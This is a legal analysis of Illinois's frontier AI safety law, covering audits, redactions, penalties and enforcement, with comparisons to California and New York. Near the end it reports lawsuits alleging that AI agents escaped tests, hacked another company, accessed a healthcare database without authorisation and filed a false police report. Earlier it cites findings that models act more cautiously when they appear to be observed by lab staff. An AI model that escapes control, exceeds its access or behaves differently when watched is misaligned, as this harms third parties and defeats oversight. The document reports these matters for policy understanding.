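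The Act bars the developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An auditing firm that owns shares in Anthropic, for example, cannot audit Anthropic. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the ban covers a firm that earns far more from the developer for consulting than for the audit, or one that depends on a single developer for most of its income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test for the company's independent evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

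An auditor may also have helped to build the controls it reviews, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that such a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules on who may provide it, but the point is sound. The Act does not mention this conflict, but it requires an "independent audit" that follows generally accepted auditing standards. Professional standards for accountants usually treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence. A developer that wants a credible report should use an auditor that did not help to build its controls.

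The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report or a lower fee for a critical one. However, the developer can still hire a different firm the next year, which could give an auditor who wants the work again a reason to be lenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at AVERI and many other organisations, recommends several protections against this pressure, none of which the Act includes. It calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between the industry and auditing firms. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

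### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. For example, the auditor can read test results that the developer redacted from a transparency report.

The provision mentions materials but not interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. An Illinois auditor would struggle to assess internal controls without talking to the staff who operate them, so its contract with the company it audits should include a right to interview employees.

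The developer may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. It may also restrict the auditor from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing materials.

A strict ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the section. The Act requires the auditor to follow auditing standards, which generally require a record of the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected these records to exist, because another section exempts any audit work papers that reach the state from public records requests. As a workable compromise, the auditor could take notes and store them in a locked room or on a secure computer at the developer's office. Latham & Watkins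 advises developers to settle such rules early and write them into the auditor's contract.

### What the audit report must contain

The auditor's report has seven required parts:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to implement them and given them real authority;
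- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that those people have;
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The words "substantially" and "material" allow small lapses. If a developer published one transparency report an hour late but otherwise complied, the auditor could probably still report substantial compliance and might not mention the delay.

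The assessment of internal controls may be the most informative part of the audit because it covers more than whether the developer broke a rule during the year. For example, an auditor might find that a company met all its commitments only because one careful employee remembered them. Latham & Watkins suggests controls such as a chief AI safety officer, a board committee that oversees catastrophic risk, and written procedures for escalating incidents.

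Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. The developer is responsible for the summary, which is all that many readers will look at. If the report found three material deviations and the summary mentioned only "strong overall compliance", the developer could face a claim that it made a misleading statement about following its framework.

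The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. Levi and colleagues take this to mean the life of the model. But an audit covers a company, which may have several models, and the text does not specify which model determines the retention period. On the strictest reading, a developer that always has some frontier model on the market can never discard a report. Storage is cheap, so a developer should follow the strictest reading.

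### What the auditor tests

Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The auditor does not have to check registration, whistleblower protections or the 72-hour incident reports, which are in other sections. But the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, so an auditor may still look at incident reporting if the framework commits the developer to it. Latham & Watkins, Levi and colleagues, and Cooley all describe the audit more broadly than the text does, as covering the whole Act.

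Section 10 does not generally require auditors to verify that safeguards work, although Cooley also expects AI audits to do so. If a developer promises in its framework that a filter will block 99% of dangerous requests, the auditor should check that figure. When the framework mentions only "a filter", the auditor just needs to confirm that it exists.

Section 10 also bans false or misleading statements, and this ban brings the auditor closest to judging safety. If a developer says its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor has to examine the tests behind that claim. The auditor has less to examine when a developer says little about safety.

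Compliance and safety can diverge widely. For example, two hypothetical companies each ask untrained volunteers to plan the production of a nerve agent using the company's new model, and each runs the trial 20 times.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in its framework | Add safeguards if 18 or more trials succeed | Stop the release if any trial succeeds |
| Outside check in its framework | None | A laboratory repeats the trials before release |
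| Successful trials | 15 | 0 |
| What the company does | Releases the model with no extra safeguards | Releases the model three days before the laboratory finishes |
| Laboratory's result | – | 0 |
| What the auditor reports | Compliance | Probably a material deviation |

Company A has released a model that helps novices with a chemical weapon most of the time, yet its audit report is clean. Company B's model appears harmless, but B could face a penalty because it has broken its own framework. The auditor must recommend how B can improve its compliance but has no duty to tell A that its threshold is unreasonable.

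The Act offers some protection against a company like A. A's framework is public, so experts can criticise the threshold. Its transparency report must summarise the test results, although the summary might be too vague to reveal the 15 successes. The Attorney General could also argue that A has no real framework, because the definition requires a framework to mitigate catastrophic risk and A's threshold does little to mitigate it. No court has considered that argument, and the Act has no test for when a threshold is too high.

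The effect on Company B may be worse in the long run. After a bad report, its lawyers might advise it to drop its promise to use an outside laboratory, and the Act would allow that as long as B published the change and a reason. Vague promises carry much less legal risk than strict ones, so developers have an incentive to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

### What the redactions hide

A developer may redact its audit report on the same grounds as a transparency report, and those grounds do not include avoiding embarrassment. Suppose an auditor writes that a developer skipped two of the nine tests in its framework because it was short of computer chips. The developer might have grounds to redact the names of the tests if they would help an attacker, but removing the whole sentence would be much harder to justify.

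The developer makes the redactions and writes the explanation that must accompany them. The Act gives the auditor no right to object to a redaction or to tell readers that it has changed the report's meaning.

The Act requires developers to send regulators a redacted copy of the audit report, though Cooley's summary calls it simply "the audit report". The state therefore does not automatically see more than the public. The Agency and the Attorney General can also request access to the report, but the same grounds for redaction apply. A request may still be faster, because the Attorney General could ask for the report soon after it arrives instead of waiting up to 30 days.

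However, Section 15(f) exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the Agency or the Attorney General from the state's Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the state to hold a full report sometimes. A developer might volunteer one, or a court might order the developer to hand one over during a lawsuit. But the Act does not entitle the state to a full report on request.

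The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer after reading only what the developer left unredacted. The office can challenge a redaction as unnecessary, but it would have to rely largely on the developer's explanation because it can't see the redacted text. If the redaction concealed a violation, a safety team employee who knew what was missing could lawfully tell the Attorney General, which makes the whistleblower rules important to the audit.

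There are good reasons to keep full reports out of government files. A detailed account of weaknesses in how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and state offices get hacked. Brundage and colleagues would still give full reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Illinois could have allowed state officials to read the report at the developer's office under the same security rules as the auditor. That would have addressed most of the concern about leaks.

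Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR deep access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In Illinois, such information might well qualify as a trade secret.

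METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures at least let readers tell how much they were taking on trust. The Act does not give auditors the same disclosure right, but an Illinois auditor could ask for it in its contract.

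Critics doubt that even this is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### Outside reviews so far

Illinois requires a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough for the risks. By the time that paper appeared, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Outsiders have already reviewed parts of Anthropic's safety work, although no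 law required it.

METR's published reviews are closer to the second kind. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic saw the review before publication and could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

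The two November reviews went deeper because METR could see extensive private data. The review of automated research comes closest to what an Illinois auditor will do, since it compared Anthropic's models with a limit that Anthropic had set, the early warning threshold. Even with that access, METR said only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold. An auditor who has to sign a certification of the results may find it difficult to be that tentative.

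Anthropic has widened this work. In October 2026 it said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Those arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic wrote the terms.

### Will there be enough auditors and standards by 2028?

Latham & Watkins expects that few firms will at first have both audit experience and AI safety expertise. It suggests looking in related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, for companies that could build up the expertise in time.

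Chiodo's standard for audits makes the shortage look worse. It requires an audit team to match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. That standard may be too high for an Illinois audit, which often examines whether a company did what it wrote down. Checking that a committee approved a release takes less expertise than deciding whether the committee was right.

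The White House has recently added to the demand for auditors. Six companies that signed its voluntary AI safety accord in September 2026 (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They have not agreed on when the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires.

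These early contracts should help Illinois, because at least some firms will have spent 2027 working inside frontier developers and can then show the experience the Act demands. Representative Didech has also pointed to a growing market that includes large international accounting firms. Only a handful of companies will need an audit in 2028, so a few competent firms would be enough. AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing, will probably not be a regular supplier. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to be the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot projects.

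Accepted standards will probably take longer. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, found no widely recognised certification or licence for AI safety auditors. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which told state agencies to study whether independent verification was feasible before requiring it.

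In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. An auditor can apply the same practices, such as those for planning, evidence and independence, to a safety framework. But the standards give no guidance on how many trials are enough to show that a model cannot help build a weapon.

The profession is starting to adapt. Desai reports that the AICPA, the main US accounting body, and a company called AIUC now offer a joint package. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The package is for businesses that want assurance about AI agents, and it would need to expand considerably to cover catastrophic risk.

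The lack of standards matters less for a compliance audit than opponents of the bill suggested. An auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether a company published its framework, hired an outside laboratory as promised, or explained a change within 30 days. Standards matter more when a framework uses terms like "significant uplift" or "adequate safeguards", because two competent auditors could disagree about what they mean. Developers can reduce this problem by writing precise frameworks, though precision also makes a breach easier to prove.

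Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Illinois has created neither, so in 2028 the state will have little way to tell a rigorous auditor from a lenient one except by reading their reports.

### Real verification or a formality?

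Supporters of the audit can point out that the earlier California and New York laws require frameworks but, according to Akerman, have no clear mechanism yet for checking whether developers follow them. The Illinois law requires an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents to check every year, and a named person to sign the result. A company that expects this audit will find it harder to quietly skip a test before a rushed release. Cooley adds that a rigorous audit can expose weaknesses in a company's risk management before they lead to a lawsuit.

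The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which opposes the audit requirement, called it "process for process's sake". The head of Chamber of Progress, a group whose partners include Google and Amazon, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but share part of the concern, warning that it could become "a checkbox exercise".

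One reason for that worry is that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, as companies update their models and the software around them. They recommend combining regular deep audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Illinois requires one audit a year. If an auditor finishes in March and the company releases a much more capable model in May, the next report on how it handled the release may not come until the following year.

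Their proposal also grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out any significant deception. They place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider the top two not yet feasible. The Act does not set a level. Its rules on access and internal controls would support an audit at the second level, but an auditor who mostly read the company's own documents could probably meet the legal minimum.

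The tests themselves may also be misleading. In August 2026, Krywko writes, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the users appeared to be AI lab employees. If a model looks safer in a company's tests than it is in ordinary use, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the company ran every test its framework required without revealing the danger to the public.

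The audit is therefore much better suited to detecting that a developer has violated its framework than to detecting that the framework is weak. It is still useful, because a published framework does little good if nobody can tell whether the developer follows it. The audits' effectiveness will depend mostly on how specific the frameworks are, which the Act leaves to the developers.

Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A developer could run it in mid-2027 on the framework it already has for California, leaving about six months to fix any problems the auditor found. The developer would also learn whether the security rules leave the auditor enough access to reach a conclusion. It would not have to publish the results, because the duty to publish applies only to the audits that Section 10(d) requires.

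Cooley warns, however, that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises companies to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the process. If a trial audit reveals in June 2027 that staff have been skipping a required test, the company can no longer claim in good faith that it follows its framework, and the ban on false statements will already be in force.

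## How is the law enforced?

Two state bodies can penalise a company that breaks the Act. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or for leaving false information in its registration. Nobody else can bring a case under the Act, so customers, rival companies and county prosecutors must rely on other laws. Latham & Watkins says only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, which is true of the larger penalties but not of the Agency's fines.

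### Lawsuits by the Attorney General

Under Section 25, a large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that Section 10(f) forbids;
- fails to have a third party perform the independent audit;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

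Because a document must be "compliant", a developer can break the law by publishing one that doesn't meet the requirements, such as a transparency report that omits the model's intended uses. None of the five items requires the Attorney General to prove that anyone was hurt.

The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", but the Act lists no factors for judging severity. A court would probably consider how much danger the developer created and whether it acted deliberately. The Act sets no minimum penalty, so a court could impose a token sum for a minor violation, such as publishing a report an hour late.

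The only remedy Section 25 provides is money, which goes into a state fund and not to anyone the violation harmed. The section does not mention injunctions, so the Attorney General would probably need authority from another law to ask a court to stop a release or order a developer to hire an auditor.

The Act lets the Attorney General request the redacted audit report, but it gives the office no general power to demand other documents or write detailed rules. Arnold and Llerena argue that states need both powers, because officials often do not know which details they need until after a serious incident. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under Illinois's consumer fraud law, but that law deals with deceptive and unfair business practices, not safety lapses as such.

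The office will therefore learn of many violations from other people. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes California's law for depending on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly addresses this problem, but it covers only Section 10 and does not start until 2028, so in 2027 Illinois will depend on tips about as much as California does.

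### Fines from the Agency

Under Section 18(e), the Agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for operating in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, filing false information or failing to pay its share of the Agency's costs on time. The Agency must give the company notice and hold a hearing, but it does not have to go to court. Over a full year, the fine comes to $365,000.

The daily fine applies to missing statements and uncorrected information, but not to late payment. A company that does not pay owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If that phrase means the debt itself, the company owes nothing extra for paying late. The Agency could argue that it means a penalty on top of the debt, because Section 18(e) applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability". Under that reading, a company that ignored a $500,000 bill would owe $1 million.

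The Attorney General might also be able to sue over a missing registration. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the Act requires a developer to "transmit", which would bring it under Section 25. A developer could reply that Section 18 says "filed" and has its own penalty. If a court accepted the Attorney General's reading, a company that stayed unregistered for a year could owe up to $1,365,000, plus its unpaid share of the Agency's costs.

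### How violations add up

The Act does not explain how to count repeated breaches. Suppose a large developer releases five new models in 2027 and publishes no transparency report for any of them. The maximum penalty depends on the reading:

| Reading | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All five omissions are one continuing violation | 1 × $1 million | $1 million |
| There are five violations, but the higher limit applies only after a court has found an earlier one | 5 × $1 million | $5 million |
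| There are five violations, and the higher limit applies from the second | $1 million + 4 × $3 million | $13 million |

The $13 million reading fits the text best. The developer owed a separate report for each model, and Section 25 refers to a "subsequent violation" without requiring an earlier judgment. A lower figure has some support, since courts often read unclear penalty provisions in the defendant's favour.

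A report that is 100 days late is probably one violation, not 100. Legislators wrote "for each day" into Section 18(e) but left it out of Section 25, which suggests that they did not want Section 25's larger penalties to grow daily.

### Duties without a penalty

Section 25 does not reach smaller frontier developers at all, and it omits some duties of large ones.

| Breach | Penalty under the Act | Other possible consequence |
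|---|---|---|
| A smaller developer publishes no transparency report | None | None obvious |
| A smaller developer hides a critical safety incident | None | Evidence against it if an injured person sues |
| A smaller developer lies about its model's risks | None | A consumer fraud case, if it misled customers |
| Any frontier developer fires a safety employee for reporting a danger | None | A case under the Illinois Whistleblower Act |
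| A large developer sets up no anonymous reporting channel | None | None obvious |

Illinois exempts smaller developers from penalties, following California's SB 53, whose penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, also applies only to large developers. There is a case for sparing a startup a $1 million penalty over a missing web page. The exemption is harder to justify for incident reports, because a serious accident is just as dangerous at a small lab as at a large one. Illinois could have set a lower maximum penalty for smaller developers instead of exempting them.

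Illinois's consumer fraud law partly fills this gap by allowing the Attorney General to seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $50,000 against a business that deceives the public. The Attorney General could bring such a case against a startup that told customers it had tested a model for dangerous abilities when it had not, but would find it much harder to pursue a startup that said nothing about testing.

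### Can a whistleblower sue?

Section 20 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers, but it sets no penalty, and retaliation is not on Section 25's list. Under Section 25(d), the Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations (a "private right of action"), so an engineer fired for calling the Agency cannot sue under Section 20.

The engineer can sue under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, an older law covering employers in general. It allows an employee to seek reinstatement, back pay and legal costs, and since 2025 the Attorney General has also been able to bring cases under it. The Act already protects an employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about conduct that she believes in good faith violates a state law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Because the AI law is a state law, these protections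 would cover the engineer's call even if legislators had changed nothing.

Section 90 of the AI law adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act for employees who disclose violations of the AI law. A developer might argue that the AI law's bar on private lawsuits applies to this clause, because Section 90 is part of "this Act". That argument is weak because the right to sue comes from the Whistleblower Act, which Section 20(f) of the AI law preserves. Section 30 also preserves existing remedies generally. The bar makes more sense as a way to stop customers or competitors from suing over a late transparency report. An employee who reports to the Agency or the Attorney General can avoid the dispute by relying on the Whistleblower Act's older clauses.

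California's SB 53 itself lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their attorney's fees, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An Illinois employee who loses her job may have a similar remedy, but she has to seek it under a statute other than SB 315.

### Two drafting errors

Section 15(f)(5) exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from public-records requests. Legislators almost certainly meant Section 20, the whistleblower section, because Section 30 is about preserving duties and remedies under other laws, not employee reports. A court could correct such an obvious error, but Illinois courts read exemptions from the records law narrowly, so a person seeking the reports could argue that this one doesn't apply. Even if that argument succeeded, the records law's general exemptions for personal privacy and confidential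 sources would probably protect an employee's identity.

The second error is in Section 18(e), which penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering. The Act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". The term most likely means a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, since only those companies have to register. A company contesting a fine could argue that the term is too vague to support a penalty, but the rest of Section 18 makes clear who must file.

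### Are the fines large enough to matter?

Fortune reported that the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A $3 million penalty is 0.006% of that, or about half an hour's revenue. A full year of the Agency's daily fines would equal less than four minutes of revenue. For a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, a $3 million penalty would be about 0.6% of annual revenue.

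At the signing, Attorney General Raoul said of the maximum penalty that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. California legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while it was still a bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A $10 million penalty would be only 0.02% of OpenAI's revenue.

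The fines alone would not stop a company from rushing a release. If a new model would add 1% to the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, each week of delay would cost about $9.6 million, more than three times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation. A company might also save money by skipping an audit. If the audit cost $2 million, the company could refuse to hire an auditor, pay the maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, and still spend less. If it refused again the following year, the maximum fine would be $3 million, more than the cost of the audit.

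Publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the penalties. Customers, investors and other regulators would learn from a lawsuit that the state had accused the company of hiding an incident or ignoring its safety promises. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals could lose far more in cancelled contracts than in penalties. Publicity deters companies only if the Attorney General is willing to bring cases, and it matters less to a company whose customers care mainly about price.

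A developer's greatest financial risk probably comes from lawsuits under other laws. Section 30 leaves those laws in place, so people injured by a model can still sue its developer for negligence. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to filter requests for help with nerve agents, but its staff switch the filter off to save computing power. If someone then uses the model in an attack, the victims could cite the framework to show that the developer knew of the danger and had a precaution available. Illinois courts also treat the violation of a safety statute as prima facie evidence of negligence, which can support a claim unless the defendant rebuts it.

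Section 25(d) is better read as preventing new kinds of lawsuit without affecting ordinary negligence claims, though the developer would argue that it rules out using the Act in such a claim. Damages for dozens of deaths could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. But victims can sue only after the harm has happened, and they might struggle to get the evidence they need.

### What the public can find out

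Section 15(f) exempts five kinds of record from the state's Freedom of Information Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents, including those from members of the public;
- summaries of risks from internal use;
- unredacted audit reports;
- auditors' work papers;
- reports from covered employees, subject to the drafting error.

A journalist who asks the Agency whether a company has reported an incident will probably learn nothing. This secrecy may encourage franker reports and keep attackers from learning about unfixed security flaws, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the state has ignored a serious report. The Agency's annual report must include anonymised information about incidents, but because there are only a handful of companies, the Agency may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

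Disclosure statements are not on the list. A member of the public could request one to see who owns a private AI lab, although the lab might try to block the request under the general exemption for confidential business information.

### Local rules

Many Illinois cities, including Chicago, have home rule, which lets them regulate local matters without the state's permission. Section 35 removes that power for "artificial intelligence frontier models", so Chicago could not require OpenAI to undergo a second audit or file separate incident reports with the city.

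Section 35 does not stop a city from regulating models below the compute threshold, and a city could probably still control how its own police use AI. An ordinance covering every chatbot offered to residents would be more doubtful, because many chatbots run on frontier models. The city would argue that it was regulating the service and not the model.

### Enforcement in California so far

The nearest precedent is SB 53, whose penalty clause is the model for Section 25. No case under that clause had come to light by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, perhaps partly because officials know little about what companies are doing. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

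California has instead used older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the violation of another statute, so the case could still involve SB 53.

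Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during testing while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint counts more than 80 losses of control during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

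The older laws offered Bonta several advantages. A state official had said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, so a case based on the reporting duty would have started at a disadvantage. The Unfair Competition Law also allows injunctions. Its penalties are only $2,500 per violation, but California courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation. Misleading 10,000 customers could therefore cost a company $25 million, while a single violation of SB 53 could cost at most $1 million. Because the way violations are counted can matter more than the maximum penalty for each, it is more important that the Illinois law does not specify how to count them.

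The case also shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Illinois could meet the same resistance. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to strengthen the law by setting "speed limits" on AI development.

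In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other private organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same general law, seeking an injunction. The fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A similar suit would be harder to bring in Illinois, where a private plaintiff under the consumer fraud law must have suffered actual damage.

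The Illinois Attorney General could try a public nuisance claim like Bonta's, since Section 30 preserves that option. The main obstacle is *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers and dealers, partly because criminals had caused the harm by misusing the guns. An AI developer whose own agents attacked another company during a test would be more directly connected to the harm, but Illinois courts have not yet decided such a case.

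## Can complying with another state's law or a federal law satisfy Illinois?

Complying with California's or New York's law does not by itself satisfy Illinois, though a developer can use much of the same paperwork in all three states. A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules once the Agency has designated it, but the federal government has so far produced little that could qualify. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would override most of the Act.

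### Illinois, California and New York compared

| | Illinois | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
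| Safety framework | From 2028 | Since 2026 | From 2027 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The Agency and the Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | Every year | None | Every two years |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | Protects safety staff, who can sue under the law itself | No provision |
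| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending text that repealed and replaced the 2025 version. Some summaries still describe the old version. Levi and colleagues, for example, give thresholds of $100 million in compute cost and 100 casualties, neither of which the amended law uses. A company that spent $80 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations might read such a summary and wrongly conclude that New York's law doesn't cover it.

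### What a developer can reuse

SB 315 has no clause that accepts compliance with another state's law. Section 17 covers only federal standards, and under Section 30 the Act's duties apply in addition to duties under other laws. A large developer that breaks its own framework could therefore owe up to $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states.

In practice, the same document can often satisfy all three states' laws. The ten framework topics and the seven basic items in a transparency report are the same in each state. A developer that has posted these documents on its website for California does not need to publish a second copy for Illinois.

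New York's wording is stricter than that of Illinois or California. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the other two require only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer that writes a single framework will probably write it to New York's standard. New York doesn't require an audit, but from 2028 the developer's Illinois auditor will check whether it kept to those details, so the two laws together may require more than either does alone.

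A developer can also easily use the same short statement to report an incident to Illinois, New York and California, if it works to the shortest deadline. For example, if it learns at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that a reportable incident has occurred, it must report to Illinois and New York by noon on Thursday 4 March, and to California by 16 March. New York's office may pass incident reports on to other governments, but the developer must still send its own report to both Illinois offices.

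For a large developer that already complies with the other two laws, Illinois adds:

- the annual audit;
- a machine-readable format for the summaries of risk assessments, which New York and California don't require;
- a second recipient, the Attorney General, for incident reports;
- a registration that the developer must renew every year, with its own fee;
- whistleblower notices that explain Illinois rights, such as the right to report to the Agency.

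Exemptions from another state's law do not carry over to Illinois either. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Illinois has no such exemption, so a private New York university that trained a frontier model and offered it to people in Chicago could owe duties in Illinois. Illinois is more lenient about giving an outsider a model mainly for research, which it does not count as deployment. New York's exception covers only development and evaluation, so the same act might require a transparency report in New York.

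### Following a federal standard instead

Section 17 requires the Agency to designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow in place of the Act. To qualify, a federal standard must:

- set requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois;
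- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act;
- require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, or stricter.

To use this route, a developer declares its intention to the Agency. Until the developer withdraws the declaration, Illinois treats it as complying with the Act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. If the developer violates the federal standard, it also violates the Illinois Act.

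New York's version is much narrower. Federal compliance replaces only the duty to report incidents, and the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report. The Illinois provision refers to compliance with "this Act" as a whole and requires no copies. Read broadly, it would let a developer drop its anonymous reporting channel for safety staff by following a federal standard that has no whistleblower rules. The words "to the extent that" support a narrower reading, in which the federal standard replaces only the Illinois duties it matches. A cautious developer would continue to register and keep its whistleblower channel open.

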